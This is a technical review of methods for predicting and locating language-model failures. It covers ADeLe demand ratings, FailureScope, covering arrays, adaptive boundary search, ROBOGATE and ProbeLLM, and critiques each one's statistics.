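Some apparent drift in question difficulty may arise because the item response model includes only one ability. Suppose one question makes a demand of 2 on operational reasoning and almost none on structural enumeration, and another the reverse. An AI model with abilities of 2 and 2 answers each correctly half the time. If its successor has abilities of 5 and 2, it answers the first correctly 95% of the time and the second still only half the time. A Rasch model would register this as a change in the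 questions' relative difficulty, although the questions haven't changed. If size mainly improves operational reasoning, as Huang and colleagues found, the failure region shrinks in larger AI models along the operational reasoning dimension but not along structural enumeration. An evaluator could predict this with an item response model that has two abilities, but not with one that only assigns each question a single difficulty.

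## Predicting failure on new tasks from rated demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues have a language model rate what each question demands, then use the ratings to predict whether a given model will answer it correctly. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. It is the most developed attempt to predict success on individual questions from tasks outside the training data.

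### Rating a question

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and identifying relevant information, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are *atypicality*, how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, and *volume*, the logarithm of the time a competent person needs to read and complete the task. A rubric describes each level from 0 to 5, with three example questions per level, and level 5 includes anything harder. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, for example 75% with four options.

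Three of the scales resemble the factors in the puzzle experiments: volume is similar to length, logical reasoning is similar to depth, and identifying relevant information is similar to clutter. The match is loose because volume combines time spent reading and working.

Zhou and colleagues took 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, including law school admission tests, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics. GPT-4o rated each question against one rubric at a time, reasoning step by step before giving a whole number, for a total of 289,944 ratings. It rated one medical question 5 for applied-science knowledge (which includes medicine), 4 for natural-science knowledge, 3 each for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and 2 or less for everything else.

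### Reading abilities from success curves

The team then ran 15 models on the whole set. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level, fitted a logistic curve, and took the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. A model's 18 abilities make up its profile.

Each point on a curve includes only questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the one being plotted. The medical question is rated 4 for natural-science knowledge but 5 for applied science, so it is not on the natural-science curve. Requiring every other demand to be zero would isolate natural science better, but hardly any real questions would qualify. Even the looser rule leaves only 3,785 questions on the Llama curve.

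The rule lets the other demands rise along with the one being measured. At level 1 no other demand can exceed 1, but at level 4 they can all be 4. Suppose a model's chance of success is σ(6 − *d*₁ − *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the levels of two demands. The curve for the first demand crosses 50% at level 3 if the second always equals the first, but at level 6 if the second is always zero.

An ability score is therefore less independent of the choice of questions than Zhou and colleagues suggest. Adding more level-5 questions of the same kind would, as they say, lower a model's average accuracy without moving its curve. But questions with a different mix of accompanying demands would move it, and they acknowledge in their supplement that the method depends on how the demands are correlated. Abilities above 5 are also uncertain because they lie beyond the last tested level, and the fit assumes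 that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20.

### From ratings to a predicted success rate

The main predictor is a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees, trained separately for each model on the 19 numbers and the model's past results. It doesn't use the ability profile. Each tree sorts questions by a series of thresholds, such as whether applied-science knowledge is above 4 and then whether logical reasoning is above 2. The medical question would end up in a group of training questions with similar ratings, and the tree's prediction is the share of those training questions that the model answered correctly. The forest averages the predictions of its trees.

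In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also give a formula that needs only the ability profile and can be worked out by hand:

*S* = [(1/19) Σ *x*ᵢʳ]^(1/*r*)

Eighteen of the *x* values are σ(*a*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ), which compares the model's ability on each scale with the question's demand. The nineteenth is the chance of a lucky guess. When *r* is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and smaller values of *r* give more weight to the weakest abilities. The team tried three values of *r*, and the formula ranked questions best at 0.25.

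Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale. On the medical question, *x* is 27% for applied science, 50% for natural science, 73% for each of the three demands at level 3, and at least 88% for the other 13. If nobody could guess the answer, the formula with *r* = 0.25 predicts a success rate of 66%. For a model with no applied-science ability but otherwise the same profile, it still predicts 59%, which is far too high for a question that needs specialist medical knowledge. Averaging 19 values gives a single decisive weakness too little weight. The formula may rank questions usefully, but its percentages shouldn't be read as actual success rates.

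### How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar tasks

A good predictor needs *discrimination*, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing has an expected AUROC of 0.5.

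*Calibration* is whether the predicted percentages match the actual ones. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates across groups of questions with similar predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the ADeLe questions correctly, so a predictor that gave 71% for every question would have perfect calibration but no discrimination.

Zhou and colleagues compared a predictor that uses the rated demands with two that use the question's text. One of the text-based predictors feeds averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings) into a random forest, and the other is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success. They tested all three on new questions from familiar tasks, on whole tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The last two tests are *out-of-distribution*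 because their questions differ in kind from those used for training.

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| AUROC, embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| AUROC, fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| ECE, rated demands | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| ECE, embeddings | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| ECE, fine-tuned Llama | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

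These figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The rated demands lose 9% of their advantage over a coin flip on new tasks and 27% on new benchmarks. The fine-tuned model discriminates as well as the rated demands on familiar tasks but loses 44% of its advantage on new benchmarks, where the embeddings become useless. Calibration holds up better, with an average error below 4 percentage points even on new benchmarks.

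Rated demands are weaker predictors for reasoning models than the average suggests. On new benchmarks, they have an AUROC of 0.826 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.740 for the fine-tuned predictor. For o1, the figures are 0.710 and 0.704, so they discriminate only slightly better, although their calibration is still much better (an error of 0.015 against 0.095). The AUROC gap also narrows for o1-mini and the four distilled DeepSeek models. Reasoning models are now the norm, so their results are a better guide than GPT-4o's to what ADeLe could do today.

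A research summary on Microsoft's *ADeLe* page gives an accuracy of about 88% for predicting how models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on unfamiliar tasks. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882 on familiar tasks, which isn't the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks.

The test questions for familiar tasks are a mixture from all 20 benchmarks, so part of the discrimination there also comes from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. Predicting which of 100 similar medical calculations will go wrong requires discrimination within a single task, which may be lower than these averages suggest.

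### What ADeLe shows about combined demands

The preprint illustrates ability profiles with a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. The system should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is too low. This reasoning works when one demand is far beyond the system, but it doesn't predict the result of a task with demands of 1, 2, 4 and 2, each exactly at the system's threshold. There, the system has a 50% chance of meeting each demand. It would succeed at the whole task about 6% of the time if it needs every ability and the probabilities multiply, as in a noncompensatory model, but 50% of the time if the probabilities average.

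The formula's results don't show which is right. On the whole set of questions, its AUROC was 0.741 with *r* = 1, 0.757 with *r* = 0.25 and 0.738 with *r* = 0, which is the geometric mean. Multiplying all 19 values would give the same AUROC as the geometric mean, because taking a root doesn't change the order of the questions. But the three results are close, and the formula treats a question that is hard to guess as if the model lacked an ability, which handicaps multiplication most.

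The random forest can learn interactions, because the effect of one threshold can depend on which branch a question has already taken. A logistic regression on the same 19 numbers, which Zhou and colleagues also tested, can only add up effects in logits. Comparing the two gives some evidence about whether addition is enough. The table shows simple averages of their AUROC scores:

| Models and test | Logistic regression | Random forest |
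|---|---|---|
| Nine non-reasoning models, familiar tasks | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Nine non-reasoning models, new benchmarks | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Six reasoning models, familiar tasks | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Six reasoning models, new benchmarks | 0.65 | 0.70 |

For the non-reasoning models, the forest's advantage nearly disappears on new benchmarks, so most of what it learned beyond the additive effects of the demands was apparently specific to the benchmarks it had seen. For the reasoning models, a clear advantage remains. It could come from interactions between demands, although the two strongest reasoning models in CogniLoad showed no detectable interaction. It could also come from the effect of a single demand. For example, a forest can learn that a demand matters only above level 3, which a model that is linear in logits can't represent. Comparing the forest with an additive model that fits a curve for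 each demand would separate the two explanations.

Removing inputs shows how much the detail of the ratings contributes:

| Inputs to the forest | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.839 | 0.747 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.644 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.729 | about 0.70 |

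For the last row, GPT-4o rated how difficult each question seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, the full set of demands beats this single rating by only about 0.05. A predictor of combined failures would need the separate demand ratings, which so far add only modestly to a general impression of difficulty.

The six most important inputs were the demand for knowing what one does and doesn't know, unguessability, formal-science knowledge, abstraction, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. Zhou and colleagues measured importance by shuffling one input and recording how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling removes both an input's separate effect and its part in any interaction, so the ranking can't show which demands compound. The ranking can also understate the importance of strongly correlated inputs, such as abstraction and logical reasoning, because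 when one is shuffled the other still carries much of the same information.

In one case study by Zhou and colleagues, several demands seem to compound. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solved 61.8% of the easy problems in OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style questions, and 13.3% of the hard ones. From the easy problems to the hard ones, the ratings for logical and quantitative reasoning shift from around 3 towards 4, those for abstraction and metacognition also rise, and those for volume and atypicality rise slightly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the model being on the steep part of its success curve. This is plausible, since the drop is 2.4 logits and six effects of 0.4 logits each would be enough to produce it, but one large effect or an interaction could also produce it.

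None of these tests holds out combinations of demands. A new benchmark may contain unfamiliar combinations, but it also differs in subject, wording and answer format, so any of these could cause a drop in accuracy. A direct test would remove every question rated at least 3 on all three of volume, logical reasoning and identifying relevant information, train on the rest, and predict performance on the removed questions. Covering all 18 scales is infeasible because six levels each give about 100 trillion combinations, but three scales have only 216. The project's site, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, invites other researchers to use the questions and ratings, so this test mostly requires a new analysis of existing data.

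The random forest would probably do badly on such a test. Suppose it is trained on the hypothetical puzzles on which length or clutter alone lowers success from 95% to 85%, but not on any that are both long and cluttered. Whether a tree splits first on length or on clutter, it groups a long, cluttered puzzle with those that have only one of the two difficulties, and predicts 85%. The logistic regression predicts 63%. A forest can describe interactions in its training data, but for an untested combination it tends to repeat the result from the most similar tested one, so it overestimates success when difficulties add up.

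### Predicting a model's weaknesses from other models

Instead of rating demands, one can look at which questions other models fail. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) collected the results of 18 models on 2,664 questions about mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four frontier models had failed. The method sorts these questions into 25 groups, mainly by which models fail them. To test it, Saban removed one model, rebuilt the groups from the other 17, and predicted which groups would contain at least as many failures as successes for the removed model.

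Copying the results of the most similar model gave an AUROC of 0.88, while a majority vote among the other models gave 0.74. This doesn't show that FailureScope beats ADeLe, because predicting the average result on a group of questions is easier than predicting a single answer, as averaging cancels out much of the randomness. The models also included close relatives, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When Saban used the five most similar models, the predictions scored above 0.94 for all six models with complete data, but 0.51 for Yi-34B. Twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and the method filled these gaps with each model's average.

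The data look suspicious. Saban classes 836 of the 1,253 questions as universal failures, and 809 of them come from two benchmarks, MMLU and MBPP. At least one frontier model failed 98% of the MBPP questions, which are short programming exercises. Much older models can solve most of these, so a fault in the scoring or the prompts is more likely than a real weakness. The method may therefore be partly predicting that every model will run into the same fault.

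FailureScope also can't attribute a failure to a combination of demands, because it groups questions by which models fail them rather than by what the questions require. In a second test, on conversations, the largest group contained 162 cases, mostly from the greatest conversational depth. All five models failed these cases, whatever skill was involved, and this floor effect hides which skills decline most in a long conversation.

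### A model's own confidence

Other methods predict failure by questioning the model or examining its internals, and Zhou and colleagues survey several of these methods. Kadavath and colleagues had language models estimate the probability that their own answers were correct, and trained them to predict success before answering. Xiong and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, or asked the same question several times and checked whether the answers agreed. Kuhn and colleagues used the probabilities a model assigns to its output to measure how much its possible answers vary in meaning.

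These signals help in studying combined difficulty because nobody has to know in advance which demands matter. The model is tested on the actual task, with all its demands at once. But small risks accumulate over a long task, so a model can rightly be almost sure of every step and still be likely to get the final result wrong. Confidence measured at each step would not show this unless the probabilities were multiplied together. It would be useful to test whether a model's overall confidence falls as fast as it should as the task gets longer.

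ADeLe's experiments don't include a confidence-based predictor, so they can't show whether rated demands or a model's own confidence works better on new tasks. In the closest comparison in the survey, Schellaert and colleagues (2025) found that their external predictor beat the models' own confidence across more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. BIG-bench predates reasoning models, which can check their work before stating a confidence, so that result may no longer hold.

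The choice also depends on what an evaluator has access to:

| Predictor | Needed about the model | Needed for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | Graded answers to a rated set of questions | The text, and a language model to rate it |
| Embeddings or fine-tuning | Graded answers to a set of questions | The text |
| Most similar model | A measure of its similarity to tested models | Other models' results on that group of questions |
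| Stated confidence or repeated answers | Permission to run it | One or more runs |
| Internal signals | Its output probabilities or internal activity | Usually one or more runs |

Rated demands are the most practical of these for deciding in advance whether to give a model a task. Once the ratings exist, training the predictor takes four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. Saban suggests that a new model's weaknesses can be identified from the most similar model without any evaluation, but if similarity is measured from the new model's own passes and failures, that already requires some evaluation.

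### How reliable are the ratings?

Five of ADeLe's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of 900 questions. Three people rated each question, then discussed large disagreements until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. But with six levels, two raters who always differ by exactly one level would still score about 0.83 by the usual formula, even though one level on these scales separates questions that one person in ten can answer from those that one in a hundred can. Some disagreements were much larger. For a question about the results of fertilization, the people rated the demand for applied-science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

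A better test of the ratings is whether they predict success and failure. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rater, AUROC was 0.835 on familiar tasks and 0.739 on new benchmarks, almost the same as with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was still the most predictable model, so its predictability doesn't come from rating questions for itself. Ratings from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters were somewhat worse, with AUROCs of 0.803 and 0.714. Ratings this noisy are good enough for ordinary prediction, but they make interactions hard to find, because a product of two ratings contains the errors of both.

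### Demands that are missing, and answers that vary

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scales, which cover only text, leave out navigation and other abilities that agents and robots need. They also excluded tasks with long written answers, which are hard to grade automatically. ADeLe therefore provides little evidence about long chains of dependent steps, where other studies found that errors accumulate.

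Some failures may also come from a model's tendencies rather than its abilities. Several experiments found that models stop early or check less when a task gets longer or more cluttered. A rating of the question can't show that a particular model will give up after finding two correct options. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, describes adding such tendencies, or "propensities", as a particularly exciting extension.

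Even perfect ratings wouldn't give perfect predictions. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on half of all questions and a 20% chance on the other half. A predictor that knows these probabilities has an AUROC of only 0.80, because the model sometimes fails the easier questions and passes the harder ones. Zhou and colleagues list lucky guesses, memorised questions, random variation between runs and sensitivity to wording among the causes of these unexpected results. An AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks may therefore be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. Running each model several times on the same questions would show how close it is.

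### Do old profiles apply to new models?

ADeLe needs a separate profile for each model, so each new model has to answer the questions and have a predictor trained on its results. Only the questions' demand ratings are reused. Since these don't depend on which models have taken the test, they should stay useful for longer than difficulties estimated from a particular group of models.

The questions become less useful as models improve. Zhou and colleagues chose benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored below 75%, but o1 already scored 84% on the final set, and few questions reach level 5. A model with 95% accuracy would fail only about 800 of the 16,108 questions, and those failures would be spread over many combinations of demands. The team proposes a second set of rubrics that would divide the current level 5 into levels 5 to 10.

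The evidence for using older models' failures to predict a new model's isn't encouraging, though it might help. When Zhou and colleagues trained one predictor on all 15 models, with a label for each model, it did no better on new benchmarks than separate predictors (0.735 against 0.747), despite having 15 times as much data. The demands that matter also differ between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most important input for predicting the Llama models, and volume was the seventh, but neither was among the ten most important for the distilled DeepSeek models. Saban doesn't claim that groups built from smaller models would apply to much stronger ones, and cites evidence that predictions based on similar models get worse when the new model is far stronger than those already tested.

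## Searching for failure regions before release

Predictors such as ADeLe's start from existing results. An evaluator who can still run tests also has to decide which combinations of factors to try. Ten factors with four settings each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, so a full factorial test with a hundred questions per combination would take about 105 million questions. Any practical test leaves out nearly all of these combinations, so it matters a lot which ones the evaluator includes.

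### Covering every pair of settings

Software testers have the same problem, because a program can have hundreds of options. One of their solutions is a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. With two settings each for length, clutter and depth, four puzzles are enough:

| Length | Clutter | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Clean | Shallow |
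| Short | Cluttered | Deep |
| Long | Clean | Deep |
| Long | Cluttered | Shallow |

Long puzzles appear with and without clutter, cluttered puzzles appear shallow and deep, and so on for every pair of factors. But no puzzle is long, cluttered and deep at once. Guaranteeing that combination requires an array that covers every triple, which with only three factors means all eight possible puzzles.

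The savings are much larger with more factors, because each test covers many pairs at once. A test of ten factors contains 45 pairs of settings. If each factor has four settings, there are 720 pairs to cover, and about 30 tests can cover them all. Fewer than 200 tests can cover all 7,680 triples.

Whether testing pairs or triples of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted these conditions in records of real software failures. In a web browser, 29% of failures needed only one condition, 76% needed at most two and 95% at most three. In medical devices, 97% needed at most two. No failure in their data needed more than six. If language models failed in the same way, a few hundred well-chosen tests would expose most of the failures caused by combined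 conditions.

There is good reason to doubt that they do. A typical software fault sits in one place in the code. If a program crashes whenever two particular options are on, a single test with both on will reveal the fault, whatever the other settings are. Difficulties that add up in logits have no such trigger. Suppose a model solves 99% of the easiest tasks, and each of the ten factors lowers its log-odds of success by 0.5 at its hardest setting and has no effect at the other three. The model succeeds 97% of the time with any two factors at their hardest, 96% with any three, and 40% with all ten. Only one of the 1,048,576 combinations has a success rate below 50%, and an array that covers every triple could easily leave it out.

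A regression fitted to the array's balanced data could still predict the result for that combination. But most of the array's tests would have only two or three factors at their hardest setting, and the model rarely fails such tests, so each would need many questions. Covering arrays should work better for requirements that a model either can or can't meet, such as an unusual output format, because these behave more like software options.

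### What random testing can find

Random testing works without assuming how many conditions combine. If a failure region covers a share *q* of all inputs, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a region that covers 0.1% of inputs, the chance of missing it falls to 5% after about 3,000 tests.

Combining factors can easily produce regions of this size. If a model performs poorly whenever all ten factors are in the upper two of their four settings, the region contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or about 0.1% of the total. Thirty random tests would have about a 3% chance of including any of them.

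Even when random tests hit a failure region, the evaluator may not notice it. Suppose the model also fails 5% of the time everywhere else. In 3,000 random tests, an evaluator would see about 150 ordinary failures and about three tests from the region. The evaluator would have no reason to group those three together without already suspecting the combination. Getting 30 tests from the region, enough to see that its failure rate is unusual, would take about 30,000 random tests.

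### Choosing each test from earlier results

Adaptive search tries to spend fewer tests on combinations whose results are easy to guess. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Run a small set of tests spread over the whole range of every factor.
2. Fit a *surrogate*, a cheap statistical model that predicts the success rate for any combination of settings.
3. Run the next test where the surrogate is most uncertain of the outcome.
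4. Refit the surrogate with the new result and go back to step 3.

In CogniLoad, for example, a search could start by testing Qwen3-32B on the easiest puzzles with 20 and 250 statements. The surrogate would estimate the 50% threshold at about 154 statements, so the search would test that length next. After finding the much lower threshold for the hardest puzzles in the same way, the search could concentrate on the line between the two thresholds and skip most of the grid.

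An outcome can be uncertain because the surrogate predicts a success rate close to one half from plenty of nearby data, or because it has no data nearby. More tests where the predicted rate is close to one half sharpen a boundary that the evaluator has already found, so finding a separate failure region, surrounded by combinations that work, requires testing where there is no data. A surrogate that adds effects in logits can't represent such a region, so using it to choose tests won't lead the evaluator to look for one. Keeping some of the tests random is therefore sensible.

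The best next test also depends on the evaluator's goal. An evaluator who wants examples of failure should test where failure is most likely, while one who wants to find the boundary of a failure region should test where about half of the attempts fail. Estimating how often users will see failures requires a random sample of the tasks they bring, because a search that favours failures or boundaries will give the wrong rate.

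### A boundary for a simulated robot

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) maps where a simulated robot arm fails to pick up an object and put it in the right place. The arm followed a fixed script, so the map does not describe a language model or any other learned system. But the study shows the whole process, from the first tests to a fitted boundary, at a scale few language-model studies could reach. Kim ran 30,000 simulations in under 14 hours on one workstation.

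The runs varied eight factors, including the object's mass and size, the friction between object and gripper, and the number of obstacles. In the first stage, the Franka Panda arm succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 runs spread evenly over the full ranges of these factors. Another 10,000 runs used a different arm with a suction gripper. For the second stage, Kim divided the range of each continuous factor into ten bins and found those in which the Panda had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. A further 10,000 runs covered these narrower ranges, with extra runs for heavy objects at low friction. Kim narrowed the ranges only once and did not use the repeated loop of fitting and testing.

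The Panda succeeded in 63.9% of the second-stage runs. Kim takes this as confirmation that the method found the transition zone, where success is between 30% and 70%, but the same average could come from mixing combinations that nearly always work with ones that almost never do. By Kim's figures, only 31.1% of the second-stage runs fell in the transition zone, whereas sampling the same narrowed ranges evenly should have put about 40% there.

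A likely reason is that the bins treat one factor at a time. The 50% boundary slopes because a heavier object needs more friction, so a box drawn around the boundary contains a lot of space on either side. A surrogate that included several factors at once could have followed the boundary.

Kim did fit such a model afterwards, with friction μ, mass *m* in kilograms, and a product term:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419*m* − 1.400μ*m*

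Setting the left side to zero gives the friction needed for 50% success:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419*m*)/(3.691 − 1.400*m*)

A 0.1 kg object needs a friction of 0.43. For a 1 kg object, Kim gives 0.62, but the equation gives 0.82 and predicts only 39% success at 0.62. Above about 1.4 kg, no friction in the tested range is enough.

Kim writes that low friction and high mass together are worse than either alone would predict. The fitted equation shows that they do less harm together than the sum of their separate effects:

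| | 0.1 kg | 1.5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Friction 1.0 | 88% | 38% |
| Friction 0.1 | 24% | 13% |

The higher mass lowers success by 2.5 logits at high friction but only 0.8 at low friction. If the two effects added up in logits, the success rate in the bottom right corner would be 2%. Because high friction makes the task easier, the negative product term means that good grip helps less with heavy objects, or equivalently that extra weight matters less when the grip is already poor. The negative sign therefore does not indicate compounding, although heavy, slippery objects are still the worst combination in the table.

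The study also shows that separate limits can be a poor substitute for a sloping boundary. Kim recommends using the Panda only when friction is above 0.49, mass is below 0.94 kg, and errors in the arm's joint positions are within a set limit. When friction and mass are both at their limits, the equation gives a success rate of 33%. Applying the joint-error limit would raise this somewhat, because the equation averages over all joint errors, including those the limit excludes.

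To support the second stage, Kim reports that a model predicting failure from all the factors had an AUROC of 0.780 with both stages and 0.754 with the first stage alone. This gain is small, and it is hard to interpret because adding the second stage doubled the data and changed the mix of easy and hard cases, which by itself can change AUROC. Kim also compares three ways to allocate 20,000 runs, but the AUROC for 20,000 evenly spread runs is the same 0.754 that the first 10,000 gave, and the AUROC for boundary sampling alone is an estimate. A fair comparison would fit one model to 20,000 evenly spread runs and another to the two-stage data, then score both on the same fresh set of random runs.

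### Adding requirements until a model fails half the time

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies boundary search to language models with a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. In its test of instruction following, each item combines one of 823 plain writing requests with up to three of 83 requirements that a program can check, such as a rule about the answer's length or format. This gives about 78 million possible items before incompatible requirements are removed.

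In each round, the search picks a request, a number of requirements, and the requirements themselves, favouring choices that have previously led to success rates near one half. The model answers the item 14 times. If the results are lopsided, the search drops the item. It then becomes more likely to use more requirements if the item was too easy, or fewer if it was too hard. If the results are closer to even, the model answers another 26 times, and the search keeps the item if the model passes between 45% and 55% of the time. The search has up to 1,000 rounds to find 50 such items for each model, but stops early after 200 rounds without a new one.

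Wang and colleagues ran this search on nine open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, then gave every item to all nine and estimated its difficulty on a Rasch scale. If the search had worked perfectly, each model's predicted average success rate on its own items would be 50%. The predictions ranged from 35% to 56%. Stronger models also received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between ability and average difficulty. The correlation was still 0.88 when the team estimated each item's difficulty without the results of the model it was made for. This is good evidence that the search finds items of roughly the right difficulty for each model.

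Rasch predictions are much less accurate for individual items, typically missing the actual success rates by about 21 percentage points, when chance alone would account for about 8. A single difficulty per item can't capture each model's own weaknesses. Results for Falcon-H1R-7B also suggest this. When Wang and colleagues added 49 items from the model's own search, its estimated ability rose from 1.38 to 1.76 logits. Harder items should make the estimate more precise, but a change this large, with a standard error of about 0.03, suggests that the new items measure something slightly different.

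Some of the items are also farther from the boundary than they look. The search keeps an item if the model passes it 18 to 22 times in 40 attempts, and an item with a true pass rate of 35% has about a 12% chance of landing in that range. Running the chosen items again would show how many belong near 50%.

It is hard to say how much time the search saves over trying combinations at random. Wang and colleagues compare its items with a set that is moderately hard for the nine models as a group, which shows that the search adapts to each model but not that it is quicker than random choice. Their data allow a rough estimate of what random choice would achieve. They composed 500 random items and found that the average success rates over the nine models roughly follow a U-shaped distribution, with most items either very easy or very hard. Under that distribution, about 44 of every 1,000 random items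 would have an average success rate between 45% and 55%. The number for a single model is probably lower, because its results are probably more extreme than an average over nine. The search probably does better than random choice, but its advantage could be modest.

The random items also provide some evidence on whether language models fail like software. On 317 of the 500, each of the nine models passed either less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. So once the request and requirements are fixed, a model usually passes nearly all attempts or nearly none. Covering arrays work best on this kind of behaviour. The pattern doesn't show how many requirements cause a typical failure, because one impossible requirement would produce the same result as three that clash.

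The search can't show which requirements make each other worse either. When an item with three requirements has a success rate near one half, each requirement gets a third of the credit, so the credit only reflects which requirements tend to appear in boundary items. Testing the final items with requirements removed would help. An item with three requirements has eight versions, from the plain request to the full set, and comparing them would show whether the last requirement does more harm when the first two are present. For 50 items, the seven extra versions at 40 attempts each would take 14,000 answers, far fewer than a factorial experiment on all 83 requirements.

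### Grouping failures into recurring modes

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, search for failures rather than a boundary. They start from questions that the model under test got wrong in five existing benchmarks. GPT-5.2 then writes new questions, using web search and a Python interpreter to establish the right answers. Each new question either covers a topic that the search has neglected or varies a question already tried. Monte Carlo tree search, a rule for searching decision trees, determines where to continue. It favours questions whose variations have often caused failures, with a bonus for those rarely explored.

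Each model answered 100 new questions per benchmark, or 500 in total, at a cost of less than ten cents per question. Across twelve models, error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B got 71% to 90% of ProbeLLM's questions wrong, depending on the benchmark. With the same question writer, two earlier methods produced lower error rates: 38% to 67% for AutoDetect and 35% to 46% for PAIR, which was designed to get around safety training. These baselines don't isolate the effect of the tree search, which would require GPT-5.2 to write variations of the same failed questions with the same tools but without the search.

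To turn failures into failure modes, Huang and colleagues have a language model describe what went wrong in each case, then group cases with similar questions and errors. They then prompt a model to summarise each group from a few typical failures and a few borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the tested model got right. The pairing is sensible because, without successes for comparison, a summary can easily describe the topic of the questions instead of the cause of the failures.

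The method finds more groups than existing benchmarks do:

| | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM reveals finer and more diverse failures. But multiplying the number of groups by their average size gives about 690 failures for ProbeLLM and 740 for the benchmarks, so the method mainly divides a similar number of failures into smaller groups. The search may create some of these groups, because variations on one question resemble each other by design and a grouping algorithm will tend to put them together whether or not they reveal a general weakness. For the five models with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted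 into no group.

Incorrect reference answers are a more serious concern for strong models. In a human check, 93.6% of the reference answers were correct. If the other 6.4% cause correct responses to be marked wrong, they matter little for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 80% of the time. But GPT-5.2 failed only 29% of the questions in a separate test on four of the benchmarks, so incorrect reference answers could account for about a fifth of its failures. The search can make this worse, because it can count a question with an incorrect reference answer as a success and then produce more like it.

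The groups also don't correspond to combinations of difficulty factors. One of GPT-5.2's five groups concerned hyperfine splitting in electron paramagnetic resonance, a specialised topic in spectroscopy. A chemist would know from this to be careful, but wouldn't know whether the model lacks the knowledge, makes mistakes in long calculations, or fails only when a question requires both specialised knowledge and a long calculation. Rating the demands of each failed question, and of the nearest question the model answered correctly, would connect ProbeLLM's groups to difficulty factors.

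### Checking a region on new tests

Any search over many combinations will find some that seem bad by chance. Suppose a model fails 30% of the time on every kind of task, and an evaluator tries 100 combinations with five questions each. On average, the model will fail at least four of the five questions in about three combinations. These will look like failure regions, although they are no harder for the model than the rest.

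The remedy is to write down the region's boundaries, generate new questions inside it, and count the failures again. With 20 new questions in each of the three combinations, the failure rate would usually fall back towards 30%, whereas a real region with an 80% failure rate would produce about 16 failures out of 20. The evaluator should also test new questions just outside the region, since a high failure rate on both sides would mean the boundary is in the wrong place.

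ProbeLLM offers a weaker form of this check. Huang and colleagues trained models on some of the failures they had found and on questions the models had answered correctly. The trained models did better on an evaluation set of failures from the same search, and about as well as before on ordinary benchmark questions. The failures therefore seem to share something a model can learn. This could be a real gap in the model's abilities, or it could be the style of questions GPT-5.2 writes or of answers it accepts, since GPT-5.2 also judged the answers during training.

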